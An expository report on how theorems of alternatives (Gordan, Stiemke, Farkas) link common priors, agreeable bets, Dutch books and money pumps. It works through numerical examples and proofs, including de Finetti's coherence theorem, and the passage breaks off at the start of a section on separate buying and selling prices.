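# Consistent beliefs, exploitable bets and money pumps: how theorems of alternatives connect them

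## States, beliefs, priors and bets

Probability theory, epistemology and game theory all study whether beliefs fit together. The beliefs may be one person's degrees of confidence in various statements, or those of several people who know different things. One standard way to check is to look for a probability distribution that agrees with all the beliefs at once. The other is to look for bets that the believers would accept and that would let someone exploit them. The central claim is that, under stated conditions, exactly one of these searches succeeds. Mathematicians call an either-or result of this kind about systems of linear equations or inequalities a theorem of alternatives.

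The claim takes some vocabulary to state properly, and most of it fits on one small example.

### States and types

A state space is the set of all ways the world might be, exactly one of which is true. An event is a set of states. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states and two people. To make it concrete, suppose that a prize is in one of five boxes in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and call the people Anne and Bob.

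Anne learns whether the prize is somewhere in boxes 1 to 3 or in boxes 4 and 5. Bob learns whether it is in boxes 1 and 2 or in boxes 3 to 5. Each has an information partition, a division of the state space into cells that do not overlap. Anne knows which of her cells contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside that cell. If the prize is in box 3, she can rule out boxes 4 and 5, and Bob can rule out boxes 1 and 2.

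Inside a cell a person still has opinions. Her type at a state is the probability distribution she holds there, given what she knows; "posterior" is another word for the same thing. In the example both people spread their confidence evenly over the boxes they cannot rule out:

| Where the prize is | Anne's type | Bob's type |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 or 2 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0) |
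| Box 3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Box 4 or 5 | (0, 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

A person must be certain of the cell she is in, and her type must be the same at every state of that cell. If her type varied within the cell, she could tell its states apart by consulting her own opinions. A type space is a state space together with each person's partition and types. Because each cell has just one type, writers often say "the probability of a type" when they mean the probability of its cell.

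### Priors, and where they come from

A prior for Anne is a probability distribution over all five boxes that gives her types by conditioning, which means setting the probabilities of the boxes she has ruled out to 0 and scaling up the rest until they sum to 1. The uniform distribution, which puts 1/5 on each box, is a prior for Anne. Conditioning it gives 1/3 to each of boxes 1 to 3 when she has ruled out boxes 4 and 5, and 1/2 to each of boxes 4 and 5 when she has ruled out the other three.

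There is another way to describe the same object, and most of the later mathematics uses it. On each of Anne's cells, a prior equals the probability of the cell multiplied by her type there. Add up the cells and the whole prior is a weighted average of her types, with the probabilities of the cells as weights. The uniform distribution is

3/5 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) + 2/5 × (0, 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2).

This is the law of total probability, which is usually stated for a single event E: the probability of E is the sum, over the cells, of the probability of the cell times the probability of E given that cell. For the event that the prize is in box 3 or 4, Anne's cells give 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 2/5, which matches the uniform distribution. Conversely, any weighted average of Anne's types is a prior for her, because the part of it that lies in one cell is a multiple of that cell's type and scales back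 up to that type. Anne's priors are therefore exactly the weighted averages of her types. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, described this geometrically: the set of a person's priors is the convex hull of her types, the smallest convex set that contains them. For Anne it is a line segment with her two types as endpoints.

Each of Anne's types is itself a prior for her. Her type in boxes 1 to 3, for example, is a prior with no weight on boxes 4 and 5. Conditioning on a cell of probability zero is undefined, so a prior has to reproduce her types only in the cells to which it gives positive probability. *Belief consistency and trade consistency* (Lehrer and Samet, 2014) includes this proviso in its definition of a prior. A distribution can then count as a prior while giving no weight to most of the types a person might have, and some results need the stricter notion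 of a prior with positive weight on every type.

A common prior is a distribution that is a prior for every person. Anne's priors all put equal weight on boxes 1, 2 and 3, and equal weight on boxes 4 and 5. Bob's all put equal weight on boxes 1 and 2, and equal weight on boxes 3, 4 and 5. A distribution that meets both conditions must put the same weight on all five boxes, so the uniform distribution is the only common prior here.

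Anne and Bob may not both have started from the uniform distribution. Hellman and Pintér consider a case in which Bob did, but Anne started from (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4). Before learning anything, she gives probability 1/2 to the prize being in boxes 1 to 3, while Bob gives it 3/5. If Anne learns that the prize is in boxes 1 to 3, her probability for each of those boxes rises from 1/6 to 1/3. If she learns that it is in box 4 or 5, her probability for each of those rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The table above is therefore unchanged once both have their information. Anne will accept and refuse the same bets as if she had started from the uniform distribution, so nothing she does after learning can reveal which prior she had.

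So we can work out from a set of posteriors whether a common prior *could* have produced them, but not whether one did. Hellman and Pintér even write that "posteriors are prior to priors". Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, recalls that he and others used to follow the game theorist John Harsanyi in calling beliefs that fit a common prior "consistent priors". If we think of Anne and Bob before they learn anything, their starting beliefs really are different, and it would be odd to call them common. By Morris's account it became standard, perhaps from Yossi Feinberg's 1996 dissertation onwards, to speak of a common prior whenever the posteriors fit one, whatever the people believed earlier. This report uses the term in that later sense.

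### Bets, common knowledge and Dutch books

A bet assigns each person an amount of money, positive or negative, at each state. The amounts are bounded and sum to zero across people at every state. A person's expected gain at a state is the average of her payoffs across all states, weighted by the probabilities in her type at that state. Throughout, people care only about expected money, not risk.

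Suppose that Bob pays Anne 3 if the prize is in box 3, and Anne pays Bob 1 if it is anywhere else. The prize is in box 1. Anne cannot tell whether it is in box 1, 2 or 3, and expects to gain (−1 − 1 + 3)/3 = 1/3. Bob knows that it is in box 1 or 2, so he expects to gain 1. Both want the bet, even though their beliefs have a common prior.

However, both of them want the bet only as long as Anne does not know that Bob wants it. If the prize were in box 3, Bob's expected payoff would be (−3 + 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3, so he would refuse. If he is willing to bet, Anne can therefore infer that the prize is in box 1 or 2, in which case she is certain to lose.

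Agreeable bets exclude such cases. A bet is agreeable if every person expects a gain from it at every state, not only at the true one. If there are infinitely many states, these expected gains must also stay above some fixed positive number. Nobody can then learn anything from another person's consent, since that person would have consented at any state. In Samet's phrasing, it is always common knowledge that all of them expect a gain.

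*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gave common knowledge an exact definition. An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. The paper also gave an equivalent test that needs no infinite list. An event is common knowledge if it contains every state that can be reached from the true state by repeatedly moving to a state that one of the two people cannot tell apart from the current one. With the prize in box 1, both Anne and Bob know that it is not in box 5. But Anne cannot rule out box 3, and if the prize were in box 3, Bob could not rule out box 5, so Anne does not know that Bob knows. All five boxes can be reached from any one of them, so Anne and Bob have common knowledge only that the prize is in some box.

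A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person taking it, that together lose money in every state. The simplest case has one victim, such as the person in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* who has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. A bookie who sells her both collects $1.02 and pays out exactly one dollar.

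A group can be sure to lose money to a bookie even when each member expects to gain. Suppose that Anne and Bob have the same information about tomorrow's weather, but Anne thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and Bob thinks it is 40 per cent likely. If they bet one unit at even odds, with Anne betting on rain, she expects to gain 0.4 and he expects to gain 0.2. Such a bet, where both expect to gain, is called agreeable. A bookie can take part of these expected gains by betting with each of them separately. Anne wins 0.8 from the bookie if it rains and loses 1.2 if it does not, while Bob wins 0.9 if it stays dry and loses 1.1 if it rains. Anne now expects to gain 0.2 and Bob 0.1, but the bookie gains 0.3 whether or not it rains, so the two bets form a Dutch book against the group. Lehrer and Samet show that, with finitely many states, an agreeable bet exists if and only if a Dutch book against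 the group does.

The losses here are hypothetical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person with inconsistent beliefs may never meet a clever bookie, and she can always decline to bet. Philosophers disagree about how much the mere possibility of a sure loss counts against her. The theorems concern only whether there are bets that would guarantee her a loss.

### Two things called a money pump

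The term "money pump" has two uses, only one of which matters here. The better known use concerns preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells a story from 1955 about a job candidate and a dean. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean, who knows this, charges the candidate $20 each time to swap a contract for one the candidate prefers. After three swaps the candidate holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. The dean can do this because the candidate's preferences run in a circle, and the story involves no uncertainty.

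The other use of "money pump" concerns probabilities that do not fit together. The two uses are related, and Gustafsson counts Dutch-book arguments as money-pump arguments about degrees of belief. Hellman and Pintér, however, define a money pump as a probability distribution. In their definition, a set of payoffs, one for each person, is a semi-bet if nobody expects a loss from their own payoff at any state. The payoffs can have any sum. A distribution is a money pump if some semi-bet has a negative expected total under it.

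Anne's alternative starting point, (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4), is a money pump with respect to Bob's types. Suppose Bob receives 2 if the prize is in box 3, loses 1 if it is in box 4 or 5, and otherwise receives nothing. Whatever he learns, he expects to break even. Under Anne's distribution, the expected value of his payoff is 2/6 − 2/4 = −1/6. An outsider who holds that distribution and has learned nothing about the boxes would therefore pay to take the other side of the bet, and a small sweetener would give Bob a strictly positive expected gain as well. The uniform distribution cannot be exploited this way because it is an average of Bob's types. If none of his types expects to lose on a payoff, its expected value under that average cannot be negative.

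### A short line of descent

The one-person half of the subject goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published posthumously in 1931. De Finetti lectured in Paris in 1935 and published the lectures in 1937 as *La prévision* (Galavotti, *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*). Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a person who breaks the laws of probability could have a book made against him. De Finetti introduced the term "coherent" for degrees of belief that don't allow this.

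In papers of 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi introduced types to model players who are uncertain about one another's beliefs. He also argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann then proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, so the two cannot "agree to disagree". In his example, two people start with a prior on which every bias of a coin is equally likely. Each privately tosses the coin once, and one sees heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are now 2/3 and 1/3. Once they tell each other these probabilities, both move to 1/2. Aumann was less sure than Harsanyi that real people have equal priors. He conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against equal priors, since people who respect each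 other's opinions do "disagree heartily", though he thought that systematic errors in reasoning could also explain the disagreement.

Economists soon concluded that a common prior rules out an agreeable bet. The converse, that people without a common prior always have such a bet open to them, came later. Morris proved a version of it in his 1991 thesis but, by his own later account, foolishly thought little of it. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994) included the result as one part of a lemma in the appendix. Feinberg found it independently in the mid-1990s. A 1990 paper by Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had already contained the equivalence implicitly, in an argument about something else. Morris's proof used Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities, and Feinberg's used the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Samet, who as Morris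 remembers it found both proofs mysterious, replaced them with a geometric argument in which a plane separates convex sets.

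## Theorems of alternatives and why they hold

Farkas' lemma, the minimax theorem and the separation of convex sets by a plane are all forms of one kind of fact about tables of numbers. If the columns of a table are bets and the rows are states, either some combination of the bets is a guaranteed gain, or some probability distribution over the states makes every bet fair. Mathematicians proved several versions of this fact decades before de Finetti's Paris lectures. The versions differ mainly in what counts as a guaranteed gain.

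### Bets as a table

Suppose that a football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. A bookmaker trades three tickets, each worth 1 if its result comes up and nothing otherwise, at prices of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20. Customers can buy any number of each ticket, or sell them to her at the same prices. Buying one ticket brings a customer these gains:

| Result | Home ticket | Draw ticket | Away ticket |
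|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Draw | −0.50 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Away win | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.80 |

We call the table A. A customer chooses a list of stakes x, one number per column, with negative numbers for tickets sold. Multiplying each column by its stake and adding the results gives Ax, the customer's total gain in each state. With stakes (1, 1, 1), the gain is 0.05 in every state, because the three tickets together cost 0.95 and are certain to pay 1.

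We can also multiply each row by a number, collect these multipliers in a list p, and add down the columns to get pA. If the multipliers are the probabilities of the states, each entry of pA is the expected gain from one bet, and pA = 0 means that every bet is fair. For example, if the away ticket costs 0.25 instead of 0.20, the multipliers (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) make every column sum to zero. The multipliers don't have to sum to 1 at first. If they are non-negative and not all zero, we can scale them into probabilities.

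So the rows are states, the columns are bets, and the multipliers are probabilities. The rows can also be a person's types, in which case each entry is the person's expected gain from the bet given that type, and the multipliers are the probabilities of the types.

### The three theorems

*Inequalities and alternatives* (Border, 2020) gives the three theorems that matter most for bets, which it dates to 1873 (Gordan), 1902 (Farkas) and 1915 (Stiemke). For every finite matrix, exactly one of the two things in each line of the table below exists. Here y·a is the sum of the products of matching entries of y and a, and an inequality between lists holds entry by entry.

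| Theorem | Either | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Gordan | stakes x with every entry of Ax positive | multipliers p ≥ 0, not all zero, with pA = 0 |
| Stiemke | stakes x with Ax ≥ 0 and at least one entry positive | multipliers p, all positive, with pA = 0 |
| Farkas | weights x ≥ 0 with Ax = b | a list y with y·a ≥ 0 for every column a, and y·b < 0 |

Applied to bets, Gordan's theorem is that either some combination of bets gains in every state, or some probability distribution makes all the bets fair. De Finetti's theorem on betting prices is essentially the same result. Stiemke's theorem has a weaker first alternative, that some combination loses in no state and gains in at least one, and a stronger second one, that some distribution giving every state positive probability makes all the bets fair.

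A bookmaker who gives away a ticket can be safe from a sure loss, and so meet Gordan's condition, but still fail Stiemke's. Suppose the home and draw tickets cost 0.50 each and the away ticket is free. A customer who takes the free ticket cannot lose, and gains 1 if the away team wins. But no combination of tickets gains in every state, because the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) make all three bets fair. In finance, a combination that cannot lose and may gain is called an arbitrage, so *Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) bases both asset pricing and coherent betting on Stiemke's version, which requires strictly positive multipliers.

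Farkas' theorem also has a target b, and its weights multiply columns instead of rows. To apply it to beliefs, take Bob's two types in the five-box example as the columns, and let b be (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4), Anne's alternative starting point. Every weighted average of Bob's types gives boxes 3 and 4 the same probability, but b does not, so no weights produce b. A suitable y must therefore exist, and one example is (0, 0, 2, −1, −1), the bet that showed b to be a money pump. Transposing the table restores the usual dictionary, with Bob's types as the rows and, as the columns, five tickets that each pay 1 if the prize is in a particular box.

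Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, derives 60 theorems like these from a single statement, on the ground that it is hard to keep track of them all. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, points out that as early as 1915, a two-page paper by Stiemke proved Gordan's theorem again without citing it, although Gordan had published in the same journal.

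The minimax theorem is closely related to these theorems. By this theorem, the most that one player in a zero-sum game can guarantee to win on average equals the least to which the other can hold her. Von Stengel derives the minimax theorem and Gordan's theorem from each other in a few lines. Deriving Farkas' theorem from either one is harder than people long assumed. In 1951, George Dantzig tried to derive an equivalent result about linear programming, but his argument missed one case. Ilan Adler gave a correct argument in 2013, and von Stengel has since shortened it. Feinberg, who used games, and Morris, who used inequalities, were therefore relying on the same mathematics.

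### Certificates

The easy half of each theorem is that the two alternatives never hold together. Suppose that stakes x gain in every state and that multipliers p make every bet fair. Then the expected total gain, pAx, is zero because each bet has an expected gain of zero. But pAx is also an average of gains that are all positive, so it must be positive, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for Stiemke's theorem, where some of the gains may be zero, because every state has positive probability and the average is therefore still positive. For Farkas' theorem, if b is a non-negative combination of the columns and y·a is at least zero for each column a, then y·b is a sum of non-negative terms, so it cannot be negative.

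For this reason a solution on one side is a certificate that the other side has none. One probability distribution and three sums are enough to prove that no combination of football tickets guarantees a gain, even though there are infinitely many combinations. Likewise, winning stakes prove that no probability distribution fits a set of prices, and anyone can check them row by row.

The hard half is proving that there is always a certificate for one side or the other. Ball does this by eliminating unknowns one at a time, as in solving simultaneous equations. Each inequality that contains the unknown x₁ puts either a lower or an upper limit on it. Requiring every lower limit to be at most every upper limit gives a new set of inequalities without x₁, which has a solution exactly when the old set did. Once all the unknowns are gone, only comparisons between numbers remain. If one of them is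 false, such as 0 ≤ −1, the multiples of the original inequalities that went into it are the certificate. Because the procedure only adds, multiplies and divides, a table whose payoffs are all fractions has fractional stakes or fractional probabilities that settle the question.

### A proof of Farkas' theorem

Geometry gives more insight than elimination into why a certificate has to exist. The non-negative combinations of the columns form a cone C, a set that contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points. If b lies outside C, we want a flat boundary through the origin with C on one side and b strictly on the other. The list y will be perpendicular to that boundary.

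Let c be the point of C nearest to b. This is the step that needs the cone to be closed, which means that C contains every point its own points approach. Otherwise, points of C might get ever nearer to b without any of them being the nearest.

Now let y = c − b, which is not zero because b is outside the cone. Starting from c and moving some distance t in the direction of a column a keeps us inside the cone, so it cannot bring us nearer to b. The squared distance from b after the move is

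|y|² + 2t(y·a) + t²|a|².

If y·a were negative, this would be smaller than |y|² for small enough t. So y·a is at least zero for every column. Stretching or shrinking c also keeps us in the cone, and neither can bring us nearer to b, so y·c must be zero. Since b = c − y, we have y·b = y·c − y·y = −|y|², which is negative, and this completes the proof.

For example, the cone of the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. If b is (0, 1), the nearest point of the wedge is (1/2, 1/2), so y is (1/2, −1/2). Its products with the two columns are 1/2 and 0, and its product with b is −1/2. As Albanese notes, the last number is always minus the squared distance from b to the cone, so this certificate also measures how far b is from the cone.

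### Strong and proper separation

The flat boundary in this proof is a hyperplane, the set of points z at which y·z equals some fixed number. In two dimensions it is a line, and in three it is a plane. A hyperplane separates two sets if they lie on opposite sides of it, but this definition allows either set to touch the hyperplane, and even allows both to lie entirely inside it. Separation is useless in that last case, because a line separates any two of its own segments. Border (2016), in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*, distinguishes several better kinds of separation, two of which matter here. Separation is proper if the two sets do not both lie inside the hyperplane. It is strong if there is a gap between the sets, so that y·z is larger on one than on the other by at least some fixed positive amount.

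By the strong separating hyperplane theorem, a hyperplane strongly separates two disjoint closed convex sets if at least one of them is bounded. The proof is again to join the two nearest points. If neither set is bounded, there may be no nearest points. For example, the region on and above the curve v = 1/u, for positive u, never meets the horizontal axis but comes arbitrarily close to it, so no line strongly separates them.

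Gordan's theorem follows from strong separation. If each row of A is treated as a point, the weighted averages of the rows make up their convex hull, which is closed and bounded because there are finitely many rows. If the hull contains the origin, the weights that produce it are probabilities that make every bet fair. If it does not, strong separation gives a direction x whose product with every row is at least some positive number, so x is a list of stakes that gains in every state. *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (2011), a work on machine learning, gives the same geometric form of the theorem, in which either some open half-space with the origin on its boundary contains all the points, or their convex hull contains the origin.

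The proof of Stiemke's theorem uses proper separation and depends on whether the origin lies in the relative interior of the hull. The relative interior of a convex set is the set without its edges, so a segment loses its endpoints and a triangle its sides. A point is in the relative interior of the hull exactly when it is an average of the rows with positive weight on each. If the origin is there, the weights are the strictly positive probabilities in Stiemke's theorem. If not, we can use a theorem that holds in any finite number of dimensions, and which Border calls strictly finite-dimensional: a hyperplane properly separates two convex sets if and only if their relative interiors have no point in common. This gives stakes x that lose in no row and, because the separation is proper, gain in at least one.

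In the free-ticket example, the prices are 0.50, 0.50 and 0, so the three rows are (0.5, −0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1). These are the corners of a triangle, and the origin is the midpoint of the side joining the first two. Since the origin is in the triangle, no stakes gain in every state. But it is not in the relative interior, so some stakes, such as (0, 0, 1), never lose and sometimes gain.

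Readers who look up proofs may find the pairing reversed. Border proves Stiemke's theorem by strong separation, but uses different sets. One contains every list of gains Ax that some stakes x can produce, and the other contains every non-negative list whose entries sum to 1. The separating direction is the probability p, whereas in the proofs above it was the stakes x. A gap between the sets therefore ensures that every state has positive probability, rather than ensuring a gain in every state as it does when the stakes separate the sets.

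When several people's beliefs are involved, bets usually serve as the separating hyperplanes. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) match strong separation with agreeable bets and proper separation with what they call acceptable bets, from which nobody expects a loss at any state and somebody expects a gain at some state.

Border also includes a theorem from Morris's 1994 paper that covers cases between Gordan's theorem and Stiemke's. For any chosen family of sets of rows, either some stakes never lose and gain in every row of at least one of the sets, or some non-negative multipliers cancel the columns and give every set a positive total. This is Gordan's theorem when the only set in the family is the set of all rows, and Stiemke's when the sets are the single rows.

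### When the cone is not closed

So far we have assumed that the cone in Farkas' theorem is closed. This is always true when there are finitely many columns, but it needs a proof. Columns are linearly dependent if some combination of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If we produce a point of the cone from dependent columns, we can subtract a multiple of that combination, chosen so that one column's weight becomes zero and the others stay non-negative. This leaves the point unchanged and lets us drop that column. We can repeat this until the remaining columns are independent, so every point of the cone can be produced from independent columns. When the columns are independent, the point determines their weights, and if a sequence of points converges, so do the weights. The limits of non-negative weights are non-negative, so the limit point is in the cone generated by the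 same columns. Each independent set of columns therefore generates a closed cone. The full cone is the union of these cones, and it is closed because there are only finitely many of them.

This last step fails with infinitely many columns, even in the plane. Let the columns be (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on, and let b be (1, 0).

No non-negative combination of the columns equals b. Every column has 1 as its second entry, so the second entry of a combination is the sum of its weights. If this sum is 0, all the weights are 0 and the combination is (0, 0). The same argument applies to infinite sums.

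But there is no certificate y either. Its first entry would have to be negative, since y·b equals that entry, and n times the first entry plus the second would have to be at least zero for every n. However large the second entry is, this sum becomes negative once n is large enough. For example, the list (−0.001, 10) meets the second condition for every column up to (10,000, 1) and fails at the next.

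So neither alternative holds. The point b lies on the edge of the cone but not in it. One hundredth of the column (100, 1) is (1, 0.01), one thousandth of (1,000, 1) is (1, 0.001), and such points come as close to b as we like. If we keep only the first N columns, Farkas' theorem applies and (−1, N) is a certificate. It fails as soon as we add the next column, so none of these certificates works for all the columns. The distance from b to the smaller cone is 1/√(N² + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows.

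Proofs that don't mention closed sets depend on finiteness in some other way. Albanese finds the nearest point with an algorithm that moves from one set of columns to another and never returns to a set where it has already found the best point. With m columns it stops after at most m × 2^m steps, but this bound doesn't show that it stops when m is infinite.

The example can also describe beliefs. Dividing each column by the sum of its entries gives a probability distribution over two states, rain and no rain. The columns then represent the opinions of infinitely many forecasters, whose probabilities for rain are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Someone who is certain of rain holds a belief that is not an average of these opinions, because every forecaster leaves some chance of a dry day. Yet no bet on which every forecaster expects at least to break even can exploit that person, because no such bet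 loses money if it rains.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem* gives the general rule. Take all the lists y whose product with every point of a set is at least zero, and then take all the points whose product with every one of those lists is at least zero. The result is the original set if and only if that set is a closed convex cone. In our example, the result is the cone together with the edge on which b lies, so any y whose product with every point of the cone is at least zero also has a product of at least zero with b. One repair is to count b as a solution whenever combinations of the columns come arbitrarily close to it. For finitely additive probabilities, a property called weak* compactness ensures that the limits are themselves probabilities. In the plane, this repair restores the either-or, but b then counts as a solution even though no weights on the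 columns produce it.

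## One person's betting prices: no sure loss means a probability

These problems don't arise when there are finitely many states and bets. In that case, Gordan's theorem answers de Finetti's question of when the prices at which a person would bet all come from one probability distribution.

De Finetti saw that a person's willingness to take a single bet may depend on how much she enjoys or fears risk. He therefore imagined someone who runs a betting desk and must accept any bet on specified events, in either direction and on the same terms. In *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, Maggis (2023) translates his conclusion that the calculus of probability is "nothing but the mathematical theory that teaches us to be coherent".

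Anne names a price q(E) for a ticket that pays 1 if an event E happens and nothing otherwise. She will buy or sell any number of these tickets at that price, including fractions of a ticket. De Finetti took the price to be her probability for E. Her prices are coherent if no combination of bets at those prices makes her lose in every state.

### The theorem

De Finetti published his theorem in 1931. Under its general form, Anne's prices are coherent if and only if some probability distribution over the states gives each event she has priced a probability equal to its price. If she has priced only a few events, her prices are coherent exactly when they can be extended to a probability on all events (Flaminio, 2021, *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*).

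*The uses of alternatives in economic theory* (Border, 2020) derives this result from Gordan's theorem in a few lines. As in the football example, each column lists the gains from buying one ticket. For an event E that Anne has priced at q(E), the gain is 1 − q(E) in states where E happens and −q(E) in states where it does not. If some combination of stakes gains at every state, a bookie can take those stakes with Anne on the other side, and she loses at every state. If no combination does, Gordan's theorem gives a probability distribution p under which every bet has zero expected gain. The expected gain from a ticket on E is p(E) − q(E), so p(E) = q(E), and the same holds for every other event she has priced.

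The proof relies on Anne buying and selling at the same price, which is why the stakes may be negative. The same argument shows that if a ticket pays any fixed amount at each state, not just 1 or 0, its price must equal its expected payoff under p.

Philosophers more often prove the theorem one law of probability at a time. If Anne's price for a ticket is negative, she will pay a bookie to take a ticket that can never cost him anything. If she prices a certain event at 0.95, she will accept 0.95 for a ticket on which she must pay out 1. If she prices two incompatible events at 0.3 and 0.4 but "one or the other" at 0.8, she will buy the combined ticket for 0.8 and sell the separate ones for 0.7. The payouts cancel, so she loses 0.1. These recipes work when Anne has priced the events involved in each law. Gordan's theorem also covers lists of prices that don't directly break any single law.

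### A worked example

Suppose A is "it rains tomorrow" and B is "the train is late". Anne's prices are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for "A and B". No two of these events exclude each other and none is certain, so none of the recipes above applies directly. A bookie sells her one ticket on A and one on B, and buys one on "A and B" from her. The middle columns show what Anne would gain from buying each ticket separately, and the last column shows what she gains from the bookie's package.

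| State | A | B | "A and B" | Package (1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Only A | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Only B | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Neither | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

She loses at least 0.1 whatever happens.

The bookie can find these stakes without guessing by trying to fit a distribution to her prices. Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ for the probabilities of the four states, in the order of the table. The prices require

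p₁ + p₂ = 0.6,  p₁ + p₃ = 0.7,  p₁ = 0.2,

and all four probabilities must sum to 1. The only solution is (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, −0.1), and the negative number rules it out. To trace where it came from, add the equations for A and B and subtract the one for "A and B". The result is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1.1. The multipliers used in this step, 1, 1 and −1, are the stakes. The left-hand side counts once each state in which A or B happens, and those are the states in which the package pays 1. The right-hand side is what Anne pays for it. She has spent 1.1 on something that never pays more than 1.

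The rule she broke links four events. At every state, a ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay the same as a ticket on "A or B" and a ticket on "A and B". *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) builds its book for additivity on this identity. For probabilities it gives

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = P(A or B) ≤ 1.

If A is priced at 0.6 and B at 0.7, the price of "A and B" must therefore be at least 0.3. It also cannot exceed 0.6, because "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. Any price from 0.3 to 0.6 is coherent with the other two.

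Geometry offers another way to find the stakes. At the four states, the tickets on A, B and "A and B" pay (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The coherent lists of prices are the weighted averages of these four points, which fill a tetrahedron. Anne's list, (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), lies just outside the face on the plane x + y − z = 1, because her prices make x + y − z equal to 1.1. The coefficients of the plane are the bookie's stakes. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) credits de Finetti with the insight that coherence is a matter of separating hyperplanes such as this one.

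### Prices that nobody can book

If every possible set of prices led to a sure loss, Anne would have no reason to change hers. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in a survey also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes this as a gaping loophole in the argument as people usually present it. As an analogy, he points out that anyone who breaks the laws of probability will eventually die, but this is no reason to obey them, because people who obey them die too.

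In 1955, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices obeying the laws of probability cannot be booked. This is the easy half of Gordan's theorem. For example, if Anne raises her price for "A and B" to 0.4, the distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) reproduces all her prices and is a certificate that no book against her exists.

The converse rules out a sure loss only for finite sets of bets placed at one time and at her stated prices. Infinite sets of bets, and bets that a bookie spreads over time, require separate theorems.

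### Possible loss without possible gain

Suppose instead that Anne raises her price for "A and B" only to 0.3, the lowest coherent value. The bookie's package now costs her 1. She breaks even if A or B happens and loses 1 if neither does. No set of bets guarantees her a loss, but with this package she risks a loss with no chance of gain.

In 1955 Abner Shimony proposed a stricter standard that rules this out. According to Hacking's *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), Shimony called it "coherence", Kemeny called it "strict fairness", and "strict coherence" had since become common. Albanese also calls the strict standard "coherence", so readers have to check which standard an author means.

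By Stiemke's theorem, Anne meets the strict standard exactly when all her prices fit some distribution that gives every state positive probability. At a price of 0.3, the only distribution that fits is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0), which gives zero probability to the state in which the package loses, so she fails the standard. At 0.4, every state has positive probability, so she meets it. Kemeny (1955), in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, shows that meeting Shimony's standard takes one axiom beyond the usual laws of probability, and calls that axiom "highly controversial".

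The assumption that no portfolio can bring in money without any risk of a loss causes little controversy in finance, because traders who see free money in even one state will take it, and prices will then change. Border shows that under this assumption there are positive prices today for one dollar in each possible state tomorrow, and the price of every asset is the total value of its payoffs at those prices. Dividing the state prices by their sum turns them into probabilities.

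Strict coherence is harder to defend as a rule for belief. Anne can admit that "neither" is possible, give it probability zero, and accept the package without contradicting herself. Hájek makes this point and also reports that strict coherence conflicts with learning. When Anne learns that some event has happened and conditions on it, she becomes certain of something that is not a logical truth, which strict coherence forbids. One reply is to require positive probability only for the states that her information leaves open. With finitely many states, if her starting distribution meets that requirement, her distribution after conditioning does too. This does not answer the first objection, that giving an open state probability zero is not a contradiction. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek argues that strict coherence is untenable.

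### Separate buying and selling prices

Few people could name one price at which they would be equally happy to buy or sell a ticket on rain. Even someone with a definite opinion might want two prices, because a seller is paid at once, while a buyer has to wait for any payout. So let Anne name a lower price at which she will buy and an upper price at which she will sell, with no bets in between.

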